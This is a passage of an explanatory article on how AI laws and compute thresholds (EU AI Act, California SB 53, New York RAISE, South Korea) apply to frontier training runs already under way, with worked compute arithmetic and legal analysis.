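# AI training runs already in progress when rules or thresholds change

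## What is a training run, and what can change while it is under way?

A training run is one continuous effort to fit an AI model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, on a computing cluster. It lasts from the start of the computation to the final saved version of the model. For the most advanced models, usually called frontier models, that takes weeks or months, which is long enough for the law to change before the run ends. Suppose a developer is 45 days into a 100-day run when a new law on AI training takes effect. The developer chose the data, the model's size and the safety measures under the old rules, and has already done nearly half of the computation. The new law may require a risk assessment before training starts, which is no longer possible, or tests that nobody scheduled. Quite possibly it has no provision for runs that began earlier, in which case the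 developer and the regulator have to work out whether this one may continue.

### Stages and checkpoints

The first and usually longest stage is pretraining. The model learns to predict billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts its weights when the predictions are wrong. The result is a "base model" with broad knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This stage is unlikely to disappear soon. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) cites OpenAI's measurements of how well its base models predict code held out of their training data as evidence that pretraining still improves the models.

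Developers call the next stage post-training. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a piece of code, and the training algorithm adjusts it according to how well it scores. Developers typically alternate between these techniques and tests until the model meets their specification. They often continue fine-tuning after release to keep the model up to date without repeating pretraining.

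The developer saves checkpoints throughout the run. A checkpoint is a copy of the model and the training state at that point, which the developer can use to resume the run or test the model. Without checkpoints, a developer who stopped a run would have to start again from the beginning.

All this makes the end of a run hard to date. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, announced in a post that a model called V9-Medium "has finished training". He added in the same post that more supplementary data was to come, that fine-tuning was under way and that reinforcement learning would begin in a few days. If a law applying to "models in training" had taken effect that day, a lawyer could have argued either that it applied to V9-Medium or that it did not.

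The start of a training run is also hard to define. Before the run that produces a named model, a company runs experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate the share of research and development computing spending that goes to the final runs of released models. They put it at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. The estimates measure spending rather than the amount of computation, cover only three companies and have wide error bars. Even so, a rule that stops only the final run would leave most of a developer's research computing untouched.

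Lawmakers have not agreed on where a training run begins and ends. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, notes that estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run, while the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a large enough fine-tuning job on a covered model as creating a distinct covered model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the European Commission's draft and final guidelines on the Act, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pretraining run and includes everything the original provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release. The start is therefore reasonably clear, but the lifecycle stays open for as long as the provider keeps working on the model.

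When another company modifies the model, the test in the guidelines is whether it used at least a third of the original compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases that fit this test badly, in which institutions fine-tuned openly available models with far less than a third of the compute and the models' capabilities changed materially and fast. A small late stage can matter more than its share of the compute suggests, which is a reason to count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning before release as part of the run.

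### How long frontier runs last

The best public figures on training time come from Epoch AI, which studied 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute at release. Their training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). In a comment on the forum post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, an Epoch researcher said that recent large runs often took up to 90 days, and gave Meta's Llama 3 as an example.

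Epoch does not expect training runs to keep getting longer for long, because a developer who starts later can use better algorithms and chips. Its median estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year. If the model must be ready on a fixed date, a run of T years does computation in proportion to T, but a longer run has to start earlier. Its methods and hardware are then only e^(−gT) times as effective as those available on the finish date, where g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40. The product T × e^(−gT) is largest when T = 1/g, or about 0.71 years, which matches the 8.6 months Epoch gives as the longest run worth doing (interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). On the current trend, frontier runs would reach this limit around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029).

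Not every recent run fits the trend. The blogger alby13 (2026) relayed a statement by Musk that pretraining a Grok model with 10 trillion parameters (weights) takes about two months. This figure is second-hand and leaves out the later stages, but it suggests that a developer with more chips can choose a shorter run. Epoch points out that, with some engineering effort, a developer can also add newly bought chips in the middle of a run. The planned end date can therefore move during the run, which can change whether the run ends before a new rule applies.

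The longer a training run lasts, the more likely a rule change is to fall in the middle of it. A developer that trains its large models back to back will have a run in progress on whatever date a legislature picks. Long notice helps because runs already under way can finish before the new duties apply. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, a gap longer than Epoch's limit for a sensible run. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are dated 18 July 2025, so any run that was more than 15 days old when the duties began had started before the Commission published its final interpretation of those duties.

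### The example run

The later arithmetic uses an illustrative run of 100,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so the run gets 40% of the peak, a share that engineers call utilisation.

- Per second: 100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP × 0.40 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP
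- Per day: 4 × 10^19 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP
- In 100 days: about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

When the new law takes effect on day 45, the run has done about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP and has 1.9 × 10^26 to go. Lawyers and engineers call the total, about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, "training compute". It measures work done, whereas FLOP per second measures speed. The law-journal article compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP per second to how fast the car is going.

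The figures are illustrative but realistic in size. In September 2024, Musk announced that his company had switched on Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips (Fortune, 2024). Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for the H800, which matches the H100 on this measure and is very close to the example's 10^15. Two years later, Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more coming. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in total. Frontier training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year, so the biggest runs of late 2026 are probably much larger than the example.

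Utilisation is the softest of the assumptions. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on H800 chips, whose memory and connections are slower than the H100's. The same cluster over the same 100 days then gives quite different totals:

| Utilisation | FLOP per day | FLOP by day 45 | FLOP by day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.3 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 35% | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
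| 40% (example run) | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 |

Reinforcement learning lowers the rate further, because the model spends much of the time producing attempts, which chips do less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume a rate of 5% to 20% for this stage in their main text, and lower rates in their appendix. If the last 20 days of the example went to reinforcement learning at 10%, the total would fall from 3.5 × 10^26 to about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The example keeps one rate throughout, but in practice computation may not accumulate evenly over time, which matters because a rule can refer to either days elapsed or computation done.

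### Three kinds of change

A new or amended rule may take effect during the run, as in the opening case, without any change to the model itself. The developer normally knows the date well ahead, and the difficulty is determining whether and how the rule applies to work that has already begun.

A training run can also cross a threshold while the rules stay the same. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the AI Act. The example run ends far above that figure, so it crosses the threshold during training, on a day the developer can predict fairly well. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. It is much harder to predict when a model will reach a capability threshold, because only testing can show that it has.

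The threshold can also change during a run. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give reasons for moving it in either direction. It might be lowered because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute. It might be raised if models above it turn out to pose little risk, or if cheaper computing brings ever smaller companies over it. In the EU, the Commission raised the amount of compute that it takes as a sign that a model is "general-purpose" between the consultation of spring 2025 and the final text that July, settling on 10^23 FLOP. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it on taking office. A developer then in the middle of a run above that size lost a federal reporting duty.

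Finally, a government or court may issue a halt order, which is a binding instruction to stop training or using a model. Unlike a statute with a published start date, a halt order can name a single developer and take effect immediately, perhaps in response to an incident that nobody foresaw when the run began. A developer can also stop voluntarily, as OpenAI did in 2026. The engineering is then much the same, but the developer chooses when to stop and when to resume.

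There are three main ways to deal with a run caught by any of these changes, and regulators of clinical trials and construction have long used similar ones. In a pause, the developer stops the run, saves a checkpoint, and intends to resume later, for instance once it has met the new requirement. Under checkpoint review, testers examine the partly trained model at set points, and the developer may continue only if the results are good enough. Grandfathering lets the developer continue under the old rule, either until the run ends or for a fixed transition period, by the end of which the run must meet the new rule.

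## When does a run cross a compute threshold?

The example run passes 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, on its third day. It passes 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the Californian and New York laws, on day 29. Both dates come from dividing the threshold by the cluster's output of about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. This assumes that all of the cluster's computation during the run counts, and none from before it, but the laws differ on which computation counts. Some also apply as soon as a developer plans to cross the threshold, which moves the legal date to the start of the run or earlier.

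### Two ways to count

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give two formulas. The first, the hardware method, multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and running time, as in the example run's total. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer reports 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

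The other method estimates compute from the size of the model and its training data, using the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, takes about four. The example run's 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP could come from training a model with one trillion parameters on about 58 trillion tokens. Such a run would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 17 trillion, so the engineers can tell from the token count how close they are to either threshold.

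Model size alone is a poor guide to training compute. Among the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, while another with 3.8 billion parameters took only 7.5 × 10^22. The short formula fits only "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many large models now use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those P must count only the active parameters. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures and the need for standard methods.

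The crossing dates depend heavily on utilisation:

| Utilisation | Passes 10^25 FLOP | Passes 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Day 8 | Day 78 |
| 35% | Day 4 | Day 34 |
| 40% (example run) | Day 3 | Day 29 |

A run can also cross a threshold sooner if it uses lower-precision numbers. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision, and many AI chips do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit. At the faster rate and the same utilisation, the example cluster would pass 10^26 operations on day 15.

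The Commission accepts any method whose result is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. A run estimated at more than about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have a true total above the EU threshold of 10^25. The margin makes no difference to the example run, which ends at 35 times that threshold.

### What goes into the total

*Recital 111* of the AI Act covers computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The guidelines turn this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

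Generating synthetic data can account for a large share of a run's counted compute. If the data is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the compute used to generate it, including any samples it discarded. Suppose that before the example run, the developer uses a one-trillion-parameter model to write 10 trillion tokens of text and keeps the best tenth. Generation needs only the forward pass, about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so the job takes 2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold.

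The guidelines also list what a provider may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave)
- research whose only benefit to the model is what the staff learned from it
- training the parent model in distillation, where a developer trains one model on another's outputs
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning
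- repeating calculations to save memory

The general rule plainly covers reinforcement learning, although the recital does not mention it by name. The computation that updates the weights counts, and the computation that generates the model's attempts probably does too, since those attempts are private data the model generated for training.

California's list of what counts is shorter than the EU's. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the Californian total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Synthetic data is not on that list, so a developer could argue that the 2 × 10^25 FLOP of data generation counts toward the EU total but not the Californian one. If California did count it, the example run would pass 10^26 FLOP on day 24 instead of day 29.

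Stopping and restarting a run does not reset its compute total under either approach. The guidelines include the compute used to train any existing weights that a developer builds on, and California counts modifications together with the original run. If a developer stops at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and resumes from the last checkpoint, the earlier compute still counts.

### Notice in the European Union

In the European Commission's text of the EU AI Act, consolidated to 27 July 2026, *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the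 "high impact capabilities" condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended much of the Act in July 2026 but left both articles unchanged.

The two-week period can begin before a run crosses the threshold, once the provider knows that it will. According to Recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, developers allocate computing resources well in advance, so they can tell before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. The European Commission concludes in its guidelines that providers should estimate total compute before the large pretraining run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin then. If it is below, the provider must track actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life.

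If the developer of the example run settles its budget 30 days before training starts, its notice is due 16 days before the start. If it instead waited until the run crossed the threshold on day 3 and filed on day 17, it would be more than a month late. The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the method. Article 52 does not require the developer to wait for permission or stop training while the Commission reads the notice.

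The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model itself and may impose a fine. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a company that trains a very large model with no plan to sell it in the EU could argue that it does not have to notify the Commission.

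A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk, and it may use forecasts of test results if the model does not exist yet. Planned safeguards do not count, because the Commission assesses what the model can do without them. While the Commission considers the argument, the provider's duties continue, including evaluating the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it against theft. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition.

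The example run would have little chance of an exemption. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP might have a good chance, because Grok 4 used about 40 times as much compute and what counts as "the most advanced models" changes over time.

### The laws that use 10^26

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier developers". Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that these are people who have "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The statute counts computing power that the developer has used or intends to use, so a company that starts the example run with a budget for all 100 days is a frontier developer on day 1, although the run will not pass 10^26 operations until day 29.

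SB 53 also differs from the EU rule because it attaches the status to the company. A developer that has already trained one model above the threshold is a frontier developer whatever the size of its next run, so day 29 changes its status only if this is its first run of that size. The state also receives no notice that a run has begun. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws, summarises the duties of large frontier developers, which are to publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and publish transparency reports. "Large" here means annual revenue of more than $500 million. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore carry out the example run without taking on the heavier duties.

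New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now follows much the same design. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, gives the Act's threshold as more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The original Act also used compute to decide which companies were "large frontier developers". The amendment replaced this compute test with a revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, which moved the law closer to California's.

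South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on operators of AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. One of the decree's conditions is 10^26 FLOP. Operators must identify and reduce risks over the system's life, prepare for safety incidents and report to the science ministry. The Act refers to computation used and does not mention intentions, so on its wording the example run reaches the Korean threshold on day 29.

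President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, came closest to the EU's early notice. It required companies that were developing very large models, or showed an intent to do so, to report both current and planned training to the federal government. The threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The developer in our example would have had to report the run before it started.

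The choice between intended and used compute determines whether a rule applies from the start of a run or only partway through. By day 29, the example developer has fixed the data, the architecture and the security of the cluster, and has used 29% of its computing budget. A duty that begins then can still affect testing and release, but not those early decisions. The weakness of a rule based on intended compute is that it relies on the developer's account of its own plans. Budgets and cluster bookings are evidence of intent, but a developer can honestly change its mind. Used compute leaves records that an inspector could in principle check, though verifying declared totals has its own problems. The EU and California rules cover both intended and used compute, so a developer that understates its plans is still covered once its used compute passes the threshold.

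### A run that outgrows its plan

Suppose a developer plans a smaller run, with 2,000 of the same chips for 100 days at 40% utilisation. The run would use 6.9 × 10^22 FLOP a day and 6.9 × 10^24 in total. That is below the EU threshold even if the estimate is 30% too low, so the developer sends no notice. On day 90 the model is still improving quickly, and the developer decides to continue to day 150. This raises the planned total to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, and the run will cross the threshold on day 145.

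Under Article 52, the developer knows on day 90 that the model will meet the condition. The notice is due by day 104, about six weeks before the run crosses the threshold. A rule based only on compute already used would not apply until day 145, when the run had five days left. Similarly, in California, a company that was not already a frontier developer would become one on the day it decided to extend a run past 10^26.

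It is harder to say when a possible extension becomes a plan, because many developers will have discussed one long before they approve it. The European Commission expects notice when a provider can "reasonably foresee" that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the condition. A written plan to continue training if results on day 80 are good enough might meet that standard on day 1, provided the developer expects good results. A vague hope of finding more chips would not meet it.

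The developer may also extend training after release. If it stops at 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, releases the model and then fine-tunes it for a year, the total could exceed 10^25. Under the guidelines, providers should monitor compute throughout the model's life, but the recital describes cumulative compute as what a developer uses before deployment. A provider could rely on that wording to leave out later fine-tuning, and no court has yet had to choose between the guidelines and the recital. This argument is weaker under the Californian definition, which includes "subsequent" fine-tuning.

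### A threshold that moves

The EU can change its threshold without passing a new act of parliament. Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. *Article 97*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either body has three months to block it and can extend that period by another three. The act can take effect sooner only if both say they will not object.

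The three-month objection period is almost as long as the example run, so a run already on day 45 when the Commission adopts a new threshold will finish before the change takes effect, unless both bodies waive their right to object. The runs at risk are those that begin during the objection period, and their developers can read the proposed figure before they start.

Suppose the Commission lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the change takes effect on day 45 of the original 2,000-chip run. By then the cluster has done 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and it will pass the new threshold on day 73 and finish above it. The developer knows this on day 45, so on the natural reading of Article 52, the notice is due by day 59. If the change instead took effect on day 80, the run would already be over the new threshold, a case for which Articles 51 and 52 make no specific provision. The two-week notice period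 can hardly have begun on day 73, when the lower threshold was not yet law, so the sensible starting point is day 80. A delegated act could specify the starting date.

The EU has been discussing a review of the compute threshold rather than a cut. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an internal Commission note, lists the review among that year's priorities. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The consolidated text of July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25. If the threshold rose to 10^26 during a run that would end at 5 × 10^25, the presumption would no longer cover the model, but the Commission could still designate it individually based on its capabilities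 or impact.

California's threshold is harder to change. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators replaced this power with an annual report from the Department of Technology. The department recommends changes to the definitions, but the Legislature has to pass a law to adopt them. This procedure is slower than the EU's, but it gives developers more warning.

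### Does compute still indicate risk?

The main objection to compute thresholds is that compute becomes a worse measure of danger over time. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year, which implies that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 27 over three years. A model that took 10^25 FLOP to train at the end of 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^23 at the end of 2026, far below the EU threshold. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs would grow 125-fold, at a rate of fivefold a year. A fixed threshold therefore misses small models with abilities that once alarmed regulators, and covers a growing number of models well behind the frontier. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months.

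The later stages of training make the problem worse. A modest amount of reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or programming. So can letting a finished model reason for longer when someone uses it, which is not training. Distillation is perhaps the clearest failure of the count, because a small model can acquire much of a large model's skill, yet the EU guidelines leave the large model's training out of the small model's total.

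Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, criticizes the idea of systemic risk itself, arguing that the term serves less as a concrete threshold for intervention than as a stand-in for how little anyone knows about these models. If so, a better compute figure would resolve little, because regulators have not agreed on what it should measure.

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a rough measure. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use it as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, and should not rely on it alone to decide which safeguards a developer needs. A first filter has to be easy to apply early, and some false alarms are acceptable if the closer look catches them. The AI Act partly works this way, since a provider can contest the presumption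 and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

The reply that a threshold only triggers scrutiny is more convincing for notices than for the duties that come with them. A two-week notice is a small burden for a large developer, and an unnecessary one does no harm. But in the EU, crossing 10^25 FLOP also brings the full set of systemic-risk duties, which stay in place while the provider argues that its model is harmless. This makes the case for raising the threshold stronger. Small models below the threshold are a harder problem, because the Commission can designate one only after somebody has noticed what it can do, and its training may be over by then. Capability tests would address the danger more directly, but they need a partly trained model, and compute is the only measure that a developer can report before the run begins.

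## Do new AI laws apply to models already in training?

New AI laws usually apply to models already in training. None of the main AI laws exempts a model because its training began before the law took effect. The EU's AI Act gives older models extra time to comply, but only if they were on the market before the cut-off. The laws of California, New York and South Korea appear to have no special rule for runs in progress, so general doctrines on retroactive law apply. These tend to let a new law govern the rest of a run while protecting the developer from punishment for what it did before the law took effect.

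Whether a new law covers a model already in training depends largely on whether the law separates old models from new ones by the start of training, the end of training, release onto the market, or use. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 used the start of training for some duties. It would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down before training began. A developer on day 45 of training when such a law took effect would already have missed that deadline. The end of training would be hard to date, as Musk's announcement about V9-Medium showed. Release is the easiest of the four to prove because it usually has a public date.

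### The EU cut-off

The transitional rules in Article 111(3) of the European Union's AI Act give providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2027 to comply if those models were on the market before 2 August 2025, when the duties began to apply. A model still in training on 2 August 2025 does not qualify for this extension.

Suppose the example run began on 19 June 2025 and ended on 26 September, so that 2 August was day 45. If the developer released the model in October, it had to comply at once. A competitor that released a similar model on 1 August had two more years to comply, although both companies had trained under the same rules until then.

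"Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays for it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this includes offering the model through a programming interface, a download or a chatbot. It also includes internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others, so a model can be on the market without a public launch. Launches outside the EU do not count, so a developer that released a model only in the United States in July 2025 and brought it to Europe in September missed the cut-off.

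Under the guidelines, a developer might be able to delay compliance by selling access to a model before it is finished. Suppose the developer of the example run had sold access to its latest checkpoint on 1 August 2025, day 44. The Commission treats all stages of a model's development as the same model and applies the two-year relief to its entire lifecycle. A literal reading would give the finished model until August 2027 as well. The Commission could reply that a half-trained checkpoint sold only to beat a deadline is not a genuine release, but the guidelines do not address the case.

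### What the Commission expects in mid-training

Several of the duties apply during training, even though the cut-off is based on release. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its lifecycle, and the provider's copyright policy also applies throughout. The Commission counts pretraining as part of the lifecycle, so the developer of the example run had to start assessing the partly trained model on day 45.

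It also had to tell the Commission about the model. Providers that were training or planning a model above the threshold on 2 August 2025 had two weeks from that date to do so. For the example run, the deadline was 16 August, or day 59.

Developers that expected difficulties were to contact the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and explain how and when they would comply. The guidelines promise "particular consideration" to companies that had never released a model with systemic risk in the EU, partly so that they could release on time. They also acknowledge that outside evaluators were still few and their methods inconsistent. All duties still apply, but a developer in mid-training can discuss timing with the AI Office, while a developer with a released model has a fixed date for compliance.

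The guidelines do contain relief from retraining, but only for models that were on the market before the cut-off. Their providers do not have to retrain a model, or make it "unlearn" material, in any of these cases:

- it is not possible to do so for actions already taken
- some of the information about the training data is missing
- retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden

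The provider must disclose and justify such gaps in its copyright policy and its public summary of the training data. According to Orrick, the final guidelines are more explicit than the draft about what providers must and need not do for these older models.

A developer in mid-training could need the same relief just as much. In the one-trillion-parameter version of the example run, the model has processed about 26 trillion of its 58 trillion tokens by day 45. If the developer kept poor records of where those tokens came from, it cannot rely on the exception for older models when it writes the public summary, but the guidelines do not require it to restart training. It would have to reconstruct the records as well as it could and negotiate with the AI Office over any remaining gaps.

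The European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, which include fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The full guidelines treat the duties as binding before that date, but direct the fines at providers that are not fully compliant when the powers begin. That wording suggests the Commission cares more about continuing breaches than about those in the first year of the duties. Providers of models in training on 2 August 2025 therefore had up to a year with duties but no fines, while providers of models already released by then had two years before they had to comply for those models.

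Enforcement may stay mild for some time. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises answers from the AI Office, which has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. The office expects those discussions to intensify after August 2026 and intends to use its formal powers when they fail. This discretion helps developers that act in good faith, but a written exemption would give them a firmer basis for planning a training run.

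### When continued training makes a new model

The two-year relief would be of little use if every update counted as a new model. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) raised the question of whether a model on the market before August 2025 keeps the relief if its provider develops it further. Under the Commission's guidelines it does, because the provider's own further work is part of the same model's lifecycle.

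The guidelines set no upper limit on this further work. A provider could take a model it released in June 2025, add a large amount of reinforcement learning in 2026 and still claim the relief until August 2027. If the provider instead used the old weights to start a second large pretraining run, the Commission could argue that a new lifecycle had begun, because it defines a model's lifecycle by its large pretraining run. Frequent updates, especially to OpenAI's models, also make it increasingly difficult to tell a new model from a modified one, according to the Joint Research Centre's external study of compute thresholds.

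Under the one-third test, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example run, a third is about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 33 days on the whole cluster, which very few companies could afford. The Commission chose a relative test because changing a large model takes more compute than making a comparable change to a small one.

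If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP, which the example cluster would reach in about 23 hours. A company fine-tuning the same model could therefore become a provider at either of two thresholds that differ by a factor of 35, depending on what the original developer had disclosed. If it does, its new model counts as having systemic risk and it must notify the Commission, but its documentation need only cover the modification.

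Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* explains how the cut-off applies to modified models. If the original and the modified version were both on the market before 2 August 2025, both have until 2027 to comply. If both came later, neither gets extra time. The case is harder when another company modifies an old original after the cut-off. If the modification meets the one-third threshold, the result is a new model with a new provider and a later release date, so on the natural reading it gets no extra time. If the modification falls below the threshold, the company that made it does not become a provider.

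### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI did not change the rule for general-purpose models in July 2026, but it did change related transitional rules. High-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, are exempt from the high-risk rules if they are on the market before those rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The omnibus postponed that start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

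The amendment also added a short transition period for generative systems, which must mark their output as artificial. Providers with a system on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. According to a recital, the four months were meant to let providers adapt "without disrupting the market". That reason does not apply to a system whose model was still in training that August, so the system must mark its output from the day of release.

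The Act's outright prohibitions, by contrast, apply to products regardless of their release date, according to the European Commission's published answers on the Act. Since December 2026, the prohibitions have included certain systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The new ban covers supply and use but does not mention training itself, so a run in progress that month could continue. The developer needs adequate safeguards before it releases the system.

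EU lawmakers have grandfathered high-risk systems, given general-purpose models a transition period and applied the rules to prohibited systems immediately. None of these approaches protects a developer for having started training, and lawmakers did not use the omnibus to add one that does.

### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 without a clause on models then in training. The omission makes little difference for transparency reports, because a developer must publish one by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing model. A model halfway through training on 1 January therefore still needed a report at release.

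SB 53's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has already started a large enough training run, even if the run began before the law took effect. If the law takes effect on day 45 of the example run, a developer above the revenue threshold must have a published safety framework that day. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, so it affects the remaining 56 days of the run as well as the release.

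New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and appears to have no transitional clause for training. A 100-day run that reaches day 45 on that date would start on 18 November 2026 and end on 25 February 2027. The developer's duties would probably begin in the middle of the run, much as they did in California.

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, the safety duties depend on how much compute has already been used to train an AI system, not on when training started or when the model is released. The example run has passed the presidential decree's threshold of 10^26 FLOP by day 45, so if it also meets the decree's other conditions, the natural reading is that the duties begin immediately. The developer could object that a half-trained model is not yet a "system" that anyone operates. The science ministry promised to hold off fines for at least a year, but that does not settle whether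 the duties apply during training.

### The American presumption against retroactive laws

When an American statute does not say whether it applies to earlier conduct, courts presume that it does not. The leading case is *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf had suffered sexual harassment at work and lost her claim in the trial court. While her appeal was pending, Congress passed a law that let victims of such discrimination recover damages for the first time. The US Supreme Court refused to apply the damages provision to harassment that predated the law.

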